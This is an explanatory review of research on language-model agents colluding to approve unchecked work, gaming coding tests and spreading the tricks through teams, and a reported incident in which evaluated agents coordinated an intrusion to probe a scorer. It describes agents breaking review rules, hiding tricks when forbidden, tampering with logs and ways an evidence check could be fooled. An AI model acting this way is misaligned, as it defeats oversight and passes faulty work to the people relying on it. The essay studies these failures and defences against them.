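A designer who can't predict every harmful action can have agents review each other's work and approve only what they have checked. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang tested whether pairs of language-model agents would follow this rule, and nearly all of them broke it. In *PROVE* (2026), Luo, Fu and colleagues trace the rule-breaking to how the game rewards its players, and largely prevent it by training a model on a different reward.

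### A rule that allows only rejection

In Shi and colleagues' game, two agents play ten episodes and remember all the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as testing a Python function or querying a database. The two then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log, which records every tool call.

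In the main version of the game, the log never arrives because it is too long to send. Each agent can send five 200-character messages per episode, or 1,000 characters in all. The logs average 5,289 characters, according to *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article about the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Rejection is therefore the only verdict the rule allows.

Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that accepts correct work or rejects faulty work. They earn nothing if they both do their tasks correctly and follow the rule, but 20 points if they both accept without checking. Their instructions are to maximise reward while complying with the rule, so the rule should take priority.

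Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the logs. Luo and colleagues report that collusion occurred in 93.6% of runs across ten models. Rzeczpospolita adds that it became the norm in 79% of runs and occurred in 66% of all episodes. The article describes three ways collusion began. Agents built on Gemini 3.7 Flash usually agreed to it explicitly. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent typically started accepting and the other followed after seeing the reward. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same conclusion separately.

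The agents don't need an agreement to accept each other's work, because the points for a verdict depend only on whether the other agent's work is correct. An agent gains from accepting even if the other keeps rejecting, whereas a pricing agent gains from a high price only while its rival's price is also high.

### Learning to ignore the rule

The agents' neural networks don't change during the game, so anything they learn from it is in their memory. After each episode, both agents find out whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private reflection that it can read later.

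Luo and colleagues tracked this process in Qwen3.6-27B, which did 87% of its tasks correctly. In the first episode, none of its agents accepted work without a log, but the game marked 91% of their rejections wrong. By the fourth episode of one run, an agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted the work. After one rejection marked wrong, 30% of agents accepted work without a log at the next verdict. Among those that kept rejecting until a third was marked wrong, 83% then accepted. By the sixth episode, every agent had accepted work without a log at least once.

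After an unsupported acceptance earned a reward, agents accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the word game Wordle, where models that remembered earlier games could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three models often needed several games to discover this, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

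The private reflections seem to help move agents from rejecting to accepting. In Shi and colleagues' published runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting 63.8% of the time after such a reflection and 11.4% of the time after any other. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero. This doesn't prove that the reflections caused the switch, since an agent might have accepted anyway and only recorded its reasons.

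*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests the role of memory more directly by deleting parts of it. The experiment used a shorter version of the game with three other models (GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second collusive episode, then resumed the game with one thing changed. When the rewards stopped without an announcement, the models colluded in 78%, 100% and 100% of episodes, respectively. Without their private reflections, they still colluded in 66%, 100% and 90%. Deleting the whole memory ended collusion in every pair. Reflections may help agents abandon the rule, but other records, such as past messages and verdicts, can keep them from returning to it.

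The reward was necessary for collusion to start. In Cahyono's experiment, 45 pairs played ten episodes each without ever receiving a reward, and none colluded.

### Breaking a rule without lying about it

Rzeczpospolita sees premeditation in the models' reasoning. It quotes a Qwen3.8-27B agent that recognised it should reject, decided the instruction was only a guideline, and accepted in order to earn more. The agent knowingly broke a rule, but doing so didn't require deceiving anyone.

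Cahyono tested for deception by having an auditor ask GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent its complete log. The partner lost 10 points if the agent answered "no." Colluding agents answered honestly all 60 times, although they had accepted the work in 50 of those cases. The test covers only one model, but it shows that agents can collude against a rule without trying to hide it.

Their behavior is still specification gaming, because it earns a high reward while defeating the purpose of the review. The real harm is the faulty work they accept. In Luo and colleagues' tests with the message limit, Qwen3.6 agents accepted 21 of 26 pieces of faulty work.

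### Why better peers need a larger penalty

Suppose an agent has no log and its peer's work is correct with probability p. Accepting the work earns the agent an average of 10p points and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.87, accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

A designer might try to correct this with a penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues analyse the following rewards for an agent without a log:

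| Verdict | Peer's work is correct | Peer's work is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −(1 + λ) |
| Reject | −1 | +1 |

Here λ is the extra penalty for harm. It works like the penalty weight in earlier sections, with a cost of 1 for each faulty piece of work that the agent accepts. The expected rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: −p + (1 − p)

Rejecting pays more when the second is larger than the first, which simplifies to

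λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The threshold rises steeply with the peer's success rate:

| Peer's success rate p | Penalty needed to make rejection pay |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | More than 1 |
| 0.87 | More than about 11.4 |
| 0.95 | More than 36 |

Accepting correct work scores 2 points more than rejecting it, and accepting faulty work scores 2 + λ points less. If a peer's success rate p is 0.95, its work is correct 19 times for every time it is faulty. Accepting that work without checking it therefore scores worse on average than rejecting it only if 2 + λ exceeds 19 × 2 = 38, so λ must be above 36. The required penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1. The penalty applies only when the unchecked work turns out to be faulty, so it must be large when faults are rare, just as a fine must be large when detection is unlikely.

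A fixed penalty is therefore difficult to choose. A λ of 12 is enough at p = 0.87 but fails once p passes 0.875. Luo and colleagues point out that p differs between tasks and models and shifts during training. A very large penalty also makes learning erratic, because rare mistakes dominate the reward.

A different problem with an automatically adjusted penalty weight is that it may not rise even when agents approve work without reading it. If the designer allows agents to approve faulty work in 5% of verdicts, and their peers are right 95% of the time, the agents can approve everything and stay within the limit.

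The formula can also justify the agents' behaviour. If λ measures the actual harm of a mistake, and that harm is below the threshold, accepting without a log is the better choice under these rewards. The rule makes sense if mistakes do more harm than that, or if the designer doesn't trust the estimate of p. A peer that was right on 95% of past tasks may do much worse on a new kind of task, which is when a review would be most useful.

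The ten models' results fit the theory only loosely. On the task sequences Luo and colleagues used for testing, the five models with the highest task success colluded in 77% of episodes on average, compared with 49% for the other five. But Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded in 85% of episodes with a success rate of 83.5%, while Gemma 4 31B colluded in only 14% with a success rate of 86%. All ten models did at least 82% of their tasks correctly, so the reward favoured accepting work unchecked for all of them, but they evidently differ in how readily they break a rule to get it.

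### An older problem with paid checkers

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes a related problem, the verifier's dilemma, in blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain together. Suppose a blockchain pays verifiers to check other participants' computations. If its penalties deter everyone from cheating, verifiers never find anything wrong, so they can save effort by reporting success without checking. Once they do, cheating becomes profitable again. As cheating becomes rarer, any fixed reward for catching it eventually fails to cover the cost of checking.

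One remedy is to plant deliberate errors for verifiers to find. In Shi and colleagues' game, spoiling 31% of the work at random would lower p, the probability that the work is correct, from 0.87 to 0.6. Any penalty above 1 would then make rejection the better choice. But the agents would be rejecting work because faults were common, not because the log was missing, and they might start accepting again when the planted errors stopped.

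### Fines and repairs after collusion has formed

Cahyono fined agents that were already colluding 10 points for every acceptance without a complete log, whether or not the work was faulty. If p = 0.87, for example, accepting without a complete log would earn an average of 8.7 − 10 = −1.3 points, and rejecting would earn 1.3. The fine should therefore have been enough to deter an agent that understood it and cared only about reward.

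Over four episodes, the fine had little effect. When it came without an explanation, the three models still colluded in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% without a fine. When an audit message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 19%, but the other two models still colluded in 82% and 86% of episodes. After a correct acceptance, the agents still received feedback that the verdict was right, and they remembered earlier episodes in which accepting had benefited them. Four episodes may also be too few for them to learn that accepting no longer did.

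Replacing one agent did not stop its partner from accepting unchecked work. With the reward stopped, the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts across the three models, although its new partner never accepted. With the reward still running, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, all 15 for DeepSeek and 13 of 15 for Gemini.

Removing the message limit worked much better. Cahyono told the colluding agents that complete logs could now get through and made one agent's work faulty. That agent's partner accepted the work only twice in 135 episodes. With the log available, an agent can follow the rule and still earn the reward.

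According to the experiment's settings, however, the delivery of these logs was scripted, so the experiment tested only whether agents would use the logs they received. In Luo and colleagues' version without the limit, agents had to send the logs themselves. Before training, only half of the verdicts came after a complete log, and in 47.5% of all verdicts, agents accepted work without one.

### Rewarding the evidence

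Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE, bases the training reward for a verdict on whether the complete log arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is worth 1 point more than accepting for any value of p. The penalty doesn't need to grow as peers improve, because it applies to every breach of the rule, not only those that let a fault through. The reward for judging correctly with the log keeps agents from rejecting everything.

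Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each, with and without the message limit. The agents still saw the original feedback, which marked most of their rejections as wrong. The new reward affected only how training adjusted the model.

PROVE also rewards each step separately. A verdict gets its reward from the table, a message gets the average reward of the two agents' verdicts, and a reflection gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. Steps in the agent's own task get +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if not. PROVE then compares each step with the same step in other runs of the same tasks. If it gave each run a single total, a run with one breach could count as a success compared with runs that had two, and training would reinforce the breach along with the rest of the run.

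The researchers tested the trained model on ten new sequences of ten episodes, with the message limit in place:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without a log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without a log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks done correctly | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Agents succeeded on 87.0% of tasks without the limit and 86.5% with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.0, so a modest loss remains possible. Rewarding agents for their own tasks seems to have protected their performance. After four of twelve training rounds, a version without that reward did 80.8% of tasks correctly, compared with 86.7% for PROVE, and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 8.3%.

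The trained agents rejected more work, so the game marked their rejections wrong more often, 164 times, up from 50 before training. But they wrote a reflection relaxing the rule after only 32% of the rejections marked wrong, down from 78%, and accepted work without a log after only 9% of those reflections, down from 72%. These percentages are approximate because Luo and colleagues identified the reflections by keywords.

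### Reworded rules and untrained peers

An agent could pass these tests by memorising one response to one wording. Luo and colleagues therefore changed the wording of the rule and the message limit without further training. In runs of six episodes, collusion changed as follows:

| Change to the game | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded rule | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Messages of up to 100 characters | 40.0% | 0.0% |
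| Messages of up to 400 characters | 51.7% | 1.7% |

The behavior doesn't depend on the rule's exact wording, but every version of the rule required a complete log. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the training would help with a different rule, such as approving code only after its tests pass.

They also paired trained agents with untrained ones. The trained agents accepted work without a log in only 8.5% of their verdicts, even though their untrained peers did so in 69.0% of theirs. Both agents did so in only 8.5% of episodes, but this low collusion rate is misleading because the untrained agents still let most of the trained agents' work through unchecked.

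### What the evidence check could miss

The reward requires the log to have arrived but doesn't require the reviewer to read it. Once the log is there, an agent that accepts without reading it earns an average of p − (1 − p), or 0.74 at p = 0.87, while a perfect reviewer earns 1. Careful reading therefore adds at most 0.26 points, and at most 0.10 at p = 0.95. Better peers no longer make it worthwhile to accept without the log, but they still reduce the incentive to read it.

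*Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a similar problem in research agents that learn from the quality of their final answers. These agents can call search tools without using what they find, so the paper proposes training them to connect their answers to the evidence.

Luo and colleagues report that trained agents rejected 70.4% of faulty work, up from 25.0% before training. Most of this improvement comes from the version with the message limit, where the trained agents rejected nearly all work, sound or faulty. The reported percentages imply that, when agents could send the log, they caught 13 of 28 faulty pieces after training, compared with 8 of 26 before. Of the 108 pieces that the trained agents accepted with a complete log, 7 were faulty. The agents may have read those logs carelessly, or the logs may not have revealed the mistake, since a log can show that every test passed without showing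 that the agent forgot to test something.

The evidence also has to be about the case in question. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up one charge on a customer's account and then refunds another. Even if the amounts match and the refund turns out to be permissible, the agent had no evidence for it. In the review game, the environment compares the messages with the log of the work under review, so a log from another task would fail the check.

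That comparison is a hand-coded rule with errors of its own. It removes spaces, cuts the true log into pieces of 50 characters, and counts the log as complete if at least 99% of the pieces appear in the messages. An agent could therefore leave two pieces out of a 10,000-character log and still pass, which might be enough to hide a failed test. Luo and colleagues don't report any agent doing this.

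The check sometimes counted a complete log as missing, because the tool that returns the log adds formatting characters and some agents copied these into their messages. When there was no message limit, comparing only letters and digits reduced the share of the trained agents' verdicts that accepted without a log from 33.0% to 21.0%, so this error explains 36.4% of their apparently unsupported acceptances. During training, the stricter check would have penalised an agent for accepting such a log, even if the agent had read every line.

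Outside the game, someone must also keep a trustworthy copy of the log. Luo and colleagues suggest digitally signed tool outputs or records that agents can add to but not alter. Agents may well try to change anything they can reach. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents trying to fool an evaluation's scorer also tried to tamper with logs.

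## Coding agents and tests that pass wrong programs

Agents that write code can tamper with the tests of their work, as they can with logs. A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing such tests as a proxy for working code, so a failed test acts as a hand-coded cost. This proxy is easy to game when a program can affect the tests that check it. The program might stop the tests before they compare anything, make a wrong answer count as right, or change the reported result. The tests then pass even though the program doesn't solve the problem.

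*EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit test gaming by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied whether test gaming can spread from one agent to others.

### Training on tests with a loophole

Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Duke University, trained four small open-weight models on hard problems from programming competitions. A leaky evaluator, which the tricks above can fool, rewarded a model with 4 points for passing the tests and up to 1 point for presenting its reasoning in the required format. A strict evaluator without the loopholes checked the same programs but did not affect the reward.

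A program counts as gaming only if it passes the leaky evaluator, fails the strict one and contains one of three known tricks. This separates gaming from incompetence, because an honest but faulty program normally fails both evaluators. In a later experiment, the researchers read 400 of the programs that met this definition and agreed with the label every time. However, a program that used a trick they had not thought of would not be counted.

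The first set of experiments used five prompts, all of which described the three tricks. One included a request to use them, one allowed them, one added no instruction, and two forbade them. One of the prohibitions also included the statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such tricks. Both prohibitions delayed gaming and modestly reduced it, but under all five prompts, nearly every program that passed the leaky evaluator did so by gaming.

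The prohibitions did not change the reward, and the problems were so hard that the models almost never solved one. A model that solved 1% of the problems and always formatted its reasoning correctly would average 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.04 points from honest attempts, compared with 5 from gaming. A model that could solve most of the problems would gain much less from gaming, so these results may not apply to it.

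The prohibitions also changed how some models explained their programs. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the written reasoning with the code in each gamed submission. When the prompt neither allowed nor forbade the tricks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B described its trick openly in 97.7% of cases. Under the two prohibitions, the figure was 0% and 1.7%, because the model either didn't mention the trick or presented it as legitimate. Gemma-3-12B still described its tricks openly in almost 90% of cases. Since the reward depended only on the format of the reasoning, the models had not learned to hide the tricks to avoid a penalty for admitting them.

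After training under the stronger prohibition, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still recognised the tricks as cheating when asked about them in general, so ignorance doesn't explain the change either. But when asked about its own code, it was more likely to call them a safeguard. For a model like this, forbidding gaming can make the gaming harder to detect from the model's reasoning.

In a second set of experiments, the models learned about the tricks not from the prompt but from roughly 47,000 artificial documents that described them as misaligned behavior. After training on the leaky evaluator, the models used the tricks anyway, with a prompt that didn't mention gaming. Two of these models, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, were the source agents in the multi-agent experiments.

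### Copying from a team library

Hu and colleagues next tested fourteen models that they had not trained to game tests. In the prompt, they told each model that it belonged to a software team with a shared library of programs that had passed the automated tests. Before the model wrote its own program, they showed it three, five or ten passing programs that a source agent had written for other tasks.

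The share of programs that copied the gaming ranged from near zero for GPT-5.5 to 84.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 with ten examples. Both are much more capable than the source agents, so capability alone doesn't protect a model from copying them. The gaming rarely spread from source agents that had read the documents or trained on the leaky evaluator but not both, appearing in at most 2.1% of programs.

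The copying models received no feedback in this test, and nobody had told them to avoid gaming. Some may have taken the trick for a team convention. Their programs still count as specification gaming, but the result doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.7 set out to cheat.

GPT-5.5's low rate applied only to its first attempt. When a model's program failed, Hu and colleagues showed it the error messages and let it try again for up to eight rounds. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 then gamed the tests at least once on 24.9% of the tasks it had initially failed. A safety test that examined only first attempts would have missed this behavior.

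Gaming also spread through plans written in ordinary language. A source agent planned the solution, and another model wrote the code. About 72% of the Qwen source's plans told the coder to game the tests, nearly always openly. The table gives the share of tasks on which four of the coders did so at least once:

| Coder | One attempt | Up to 16 attempts, same plan | Up to 16 attempts, revised plans |
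|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

With an ordinary planner, no coder's gaming rate exceeded 1.0% even after repeated failures, so the failures alone did not cause the gaming. Most coders disregarded most of the bad plans. Claude Opus 4.7 gamed the tests far less often when given these plans than after seeing ten examples of gamed code. This may be because a plan that openly proposes cheating is easier to recognise than a file that appears to be part of the team's normal work.

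### When gaming grows and when it dies out

To see what happens after the source agent leaves, Hu and colleagues ran coders in chains of six, with the same model in every position. The first coder saw the source agent's passing programs. Each later coder saw only the previous coder's passing programs, and nobody removed the gamed ones.

The leaky evaluator increases the share of gamed programs at each step because it discards honest programs that fail. Suppose a coder writes 100 programs, of which 5 game the tests, 20 pass honestly and 75 fail. Gamed programs are 5% of its work but 20% of the 25 programs that pass, which are the ones the next coder might see.

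Hu and colleagues derive a condition for growth. Let x be the share of gamed programs among a coder's passing work, and let k be the number of examples that the next coder sees. If x is small, the chance that one of those examples is gamed is about k × x. Let θ be the probability that a coder games the tests after seeing exactly one gamed example, and u the probability that it passes without gaming after seeing none. The next coder then produces gamed programs at a rate of about k × x × θ and other passing programs at a rate of about u, so

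new x ≈ (k × θ / u) × x

Gaming that starts small spreads if the growth factor, shown in brackets, is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples and θ = 0.1, a coder that passes 80% of its tasks without gaming has a growth factor of 0.625. If 2% of the examples are gamed, about 1.3% of the next coder's passing programs will be. On harder tasks, where the coder passes only 25% without gaming, the factor is 2 and the share rises to about 4%. Harder tasks can therefore make gaming spread even if the coders' tendency to copy it stays the same.

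The formula assumes that coders never game the tests without having seen an example. It also applies only while gamed programs are rare. Once they are common, a coder may see several at once, and gaming can grow even if the factor is below 1.

The chains fit this account. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the full set of tasks, starting from the Gemma source's programs, gaming died out. On tasks the model solved in at most half its attempts, gaming grew, rising sharply between the second and third coders. The growth factor on these tasks was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the gamed examples included comments justifying the trick, and below 1 when they did not.

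Claude Opus 4.8 judged that these justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Ten examples from the sixth coder led another model, Qwen3-235B, to game the tests in 87.1% of its programs, while the original Gemma source influenced it less. The comments may not be the only reason, because later coders also placed the trick inside otherwise normal code, which could make it look more legitimate.

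Hu and colleagues tested the formula by adding programs that had passed the strict evaluator. If a share s of the candidates for the library comes from this supply, the growth factor becomes

(1 − s) × k × θ / ((1 − s) × u + s)

From their measurements, they calculated that the factor would fall to 1 when s was about 0.53. In three chains per condition, gaming grew with no added programs, persisted at s = 0.36, and declined at 0.53 and 0.69. At 0.69, it had disappeared by the third coder. Adding sound programs could therefore protect a team, but the team would need a strict evaluator to identify them, and it could use the same evaluator to remove the gamed programs directly.

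### Who gets the work and whose answer survives

Gaming can affect a team even if no other agent copies it. In another experiment, an orchestrator model assigned each task to one of four coders, one of which was a source agent. The orchestrator was instructed to get as many tasks solved correctly as possible at a low cost. It received each coder's previous programs, costs and pass rate on the leaky evaluator.

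For comparison, Hu and colleagues replaced the source agent with an ordinary version of the same model under the same label and price. Several orchestrators chose the source agent more often than the ordinary version. Several also did so without information about cost or model size, so the source agent's low price doesn't fully explain the preference. The inflated pass rate misled them much as spoofed inputs would, though no agent was trying to deceive them. If the team also shares its code, giving more work to the source agent exposes the other coders to more gamed examples.

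Asking several agents for an answer offers some protection. Hu and colleagues had a source agent and three other coders attempt the same task separately. An aggregator then saw all four programs and their test results, but not which agent wrote each program. To produce the team's final program, it could choose one, combine several or start again.

If at least one of the other coders' programs had also passed the leaky evaluator, at most 0.9% of final programs gamed the tests, whichever model was the aggregator. If only the source agent's program had passed, the rate depended on the aggregator:

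| Aggregator | Final programs that gamed the tests, Qwen source | Final programs that gamed the tests, Gemma source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Pooling therefore works least well on tasks that the honest coders fail, and gaming also spreads most easily between coders on those tasks. A team that must always deliver something then has little to choose from except gamed programs, unless its aggregator is willing to submit a program that will probably fail.

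### Code review

Hu and colleagues tested code review on teams in which the Qwen source wrote the plans. In the simplest version, each coder reviewed its own program before submitting it, to check whether the program solved the problem or only exploited the tests. The prompt did not describe any particular trick. Every coder gamed the tests less often with this review, but most still did so on some tasks.

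They also gave programs to separate reviewers that could accept or reject them. These reviewers could read the code, unlike the agents in the peer-review game, which approved work without its log. The reviewers blocked most gamed programs, but most reviewers let more through when told that the program had passed all its tests. Every gamed program passes those tests by definition, so this was no reason to rule out gaming.

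In a third version, the reviewer sent rejected programs back to the team with comments, up to four times per task. Thirteen models served as both coders and reviewers, in different pairs. Every reviewer reduced the share of tasks on which the team delivered a gamed program, and several reduced it to zero or nearly zero with every coder.

Even the reviewers with the fewest gamed deliveries rejected some genuine solutions. To count these errors, the researchers read every submitted program that had passed the strict evaluator and kept only the genuine solutions. Wrongly rejecting a program caused extra work, but the task did not always fail, because the team could revise the program and resubmit it.

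Wrong rejections can also help gaming to spread. If only programs that pass review enter the library, the growth factor becomes

growth factor × (share of gamed programs accepted / share of other passing programs accepted)

Suppose the growth factor is 3.40 without review, as in the difficult Gemini tasks, and a reviewer accepts 20% of gamed programs. If the reviewer accepts 90% of the other programs, the factor falls to about 0.76 and gaming dies out. If it accepts only 50% of them, the factor is 1.36 and gaming still grows, because the reviewer has rejected too many of the programs that would have diluted the gamed ones. A reviewer that rejects half of each kind leaves the factor unchanged. The calculation assumes that the reviews don't change how coders write their programs.

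*EvilGenie* also supports using a model as a reviewer. Its judge model was very good at detecting gaming in clear cases, and adding tests the coding agents had not seen improved detection only slightly. Unseen tests can catch a program that has memorised the known answers, but not one that interferes with the testing process, unless the tests run somewhere the program can't affect.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking final programs with a second evaluator that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and treating code, plans and memories from other agents as untrusted. Their experiments cover only short Python tasks, and they tested review only against gaming that began with a plan. Reviewers might do worse with gamed code that has gained a convincing justification while passing through several coders.

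### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation cooperated to game a test outside any such experiment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while doing so. The test, ExploitGym, scored them on breaking into software and retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt and two colleagues from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check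 how they got it, so the attack did not improve their scores. The incident shows that agents can organise to game a test on a large scale without being told to. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the same agents would have done the same on tasks they could solve.

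## Are learned costs harder to exploit than hand-coded ones?

No published experiment appears to have compared learned and hand-coded costs fairly, by training the same team of agents equally hard against each. The indirect evidence doesn't show that learned costs are safer in general. Hu and colleagues' agents learned to fool coding tests written by people, using tricks that the tests did not rule out. A model fitted to examples of good and bad behaviour doesn't need anyone to list the tricks in advance, but agents exploit learned costs too, through different weak points.

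### Missing rules and missing data

Many constraints are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a human driver who avoids endangering passers-by even when in a hurry. An agent rewarded only for a short journey has no reason to do the same. A learned cost can penalise a situation because it resembles bad examples, even if nobody has described it. Engineers can also retrain the model when agents find an exploit.

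The argument for hand-coded costs is that people can read them. Anyone inspecting the warehouse robot can see which side has no bumper, and adding one there fixes the gap without creating another. People can't inspect the parts of a neural network this way, and retraining it to correct one error can create others.

Both arguments have limits. The hide-and-seek researchers could read every line of their simulator and still didn't foresee box surfing, because reading a rule doesn't reveal what its author overlooked. A loophole that stays in place also helps the agents, since a trick that works once keeps working and can spread to other agents.

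Suppose engineers replace the robot's bumper with a camera and a model trained on 10,000 labelled clips. The model detects contact on every side, but if hardly any clips show a person crouching behind a shelf, it may predict almost no cost for hitting one. The bumper rule fails in every situation that involves the side it omits, however common, whereas the model fails in situations with few training examples. The model may therefore look much better at first, while the robots still behave much as they did in the clips. Training then changes their behaviour and leads them to the model's mistakes, as it led the team with 100 routes to the only route with a wrong prediction.

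Data is more likely to be thin for teams than for single robots. If one robot can be in any of ten places, 10,000 clips provide about 1,000 examples of each. Five robots have 100,000 possible arrangements, so 10,000 clips show at most a tenth of them. A hand-coded rule that no two robots may share a place covers all 100,000, but it would miss dangers its author hadn't considered, such as robots in five different places blocking a fire exit.

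### How far agents can optimise a learned scorer

In an early failure from 2017, a robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball learned instead to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had trained the hand on a reward model fitted to people's choices between short video clips. The reward model may have predicted those choices accurately, since the people were fooled too. A hand-coded check using a touch sensor in the fingers would have exposed the trick.

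Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true result changes as optimisation continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of answers written by a language model, and they trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the language model's answers for the proxy score and checked the gold score.

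One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects its favourite. The other is reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved the answers from the original model's by d, the square root of a standard statistical measure called the KL divergence. The gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

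reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how much the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors undo the improvement. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from about 570,000 gives an answer with a higher proxy score but lowers the gold score to 1.05. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

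Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Unlike Pan and colleagues' traffic agents, a larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for stronger models.

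*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more data would help. In a simplified model of choosing between answers, they prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

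σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, and p is the probability that any given answer suits a new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit on the gain, not further optimisation. But the logarithm grows slowly, so with p = 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

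Their experiments covered the same range of data, and the results closely fitted the predicted shape. An AI model again supplied the judgements, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. The proof also assumes that someone chooses the comparisons without knowing which answers are good. Labelling the exploits that agents find might therefore work better than labelling 500 times as many ordinary examples.

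These studies concern rewards, which agents try to maximize. Agents only have to keep a cost below its limit, so they have less reason to keep lowering it. But they still gain from any violation that increases their reward if the model assigns it a low cost.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Engineers usually test a learned cost on data held out from training, but a good result can mislead. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but how low it has to be depends on the data. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic sets of data on which a model can achieve that error and still produce a bad policy when optimised.

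The reason is that the average hides errors in rare situations. If a situation makes up a share s of the data, then

largest possible error there = average error / s

A cost model with an average error of 0.001 can be wrong by up to 0.01 in a situation that makes up 10% of the data, and by up to 1, the whole cost of a contact, in one that makes up 0.1%. An agent that learns to spend all its time in the rarer situation could then cause a contact at every step at a predicted cost of zero. Testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the situation is just as rare there. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures remain possible when training also penalises the agent for straying from a reference policy.

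The formula applies equally to a hand-coded cost. A bumper tested only on collisions from the front would pass even if it failed in collisions from the side. But a designer can also inspect the bumper, whereas test results are often the main evidence that a model works.

### Adversaries against superhuman Go programs

Accuracy in normal use also gave little protection to KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. It chooses moves by searching ahead and using a neural network, trained by self-play, to estimate who is winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. The adversary won by finding positions that KataGo misjudged rather than by playing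 well, since amateur players could beat it.

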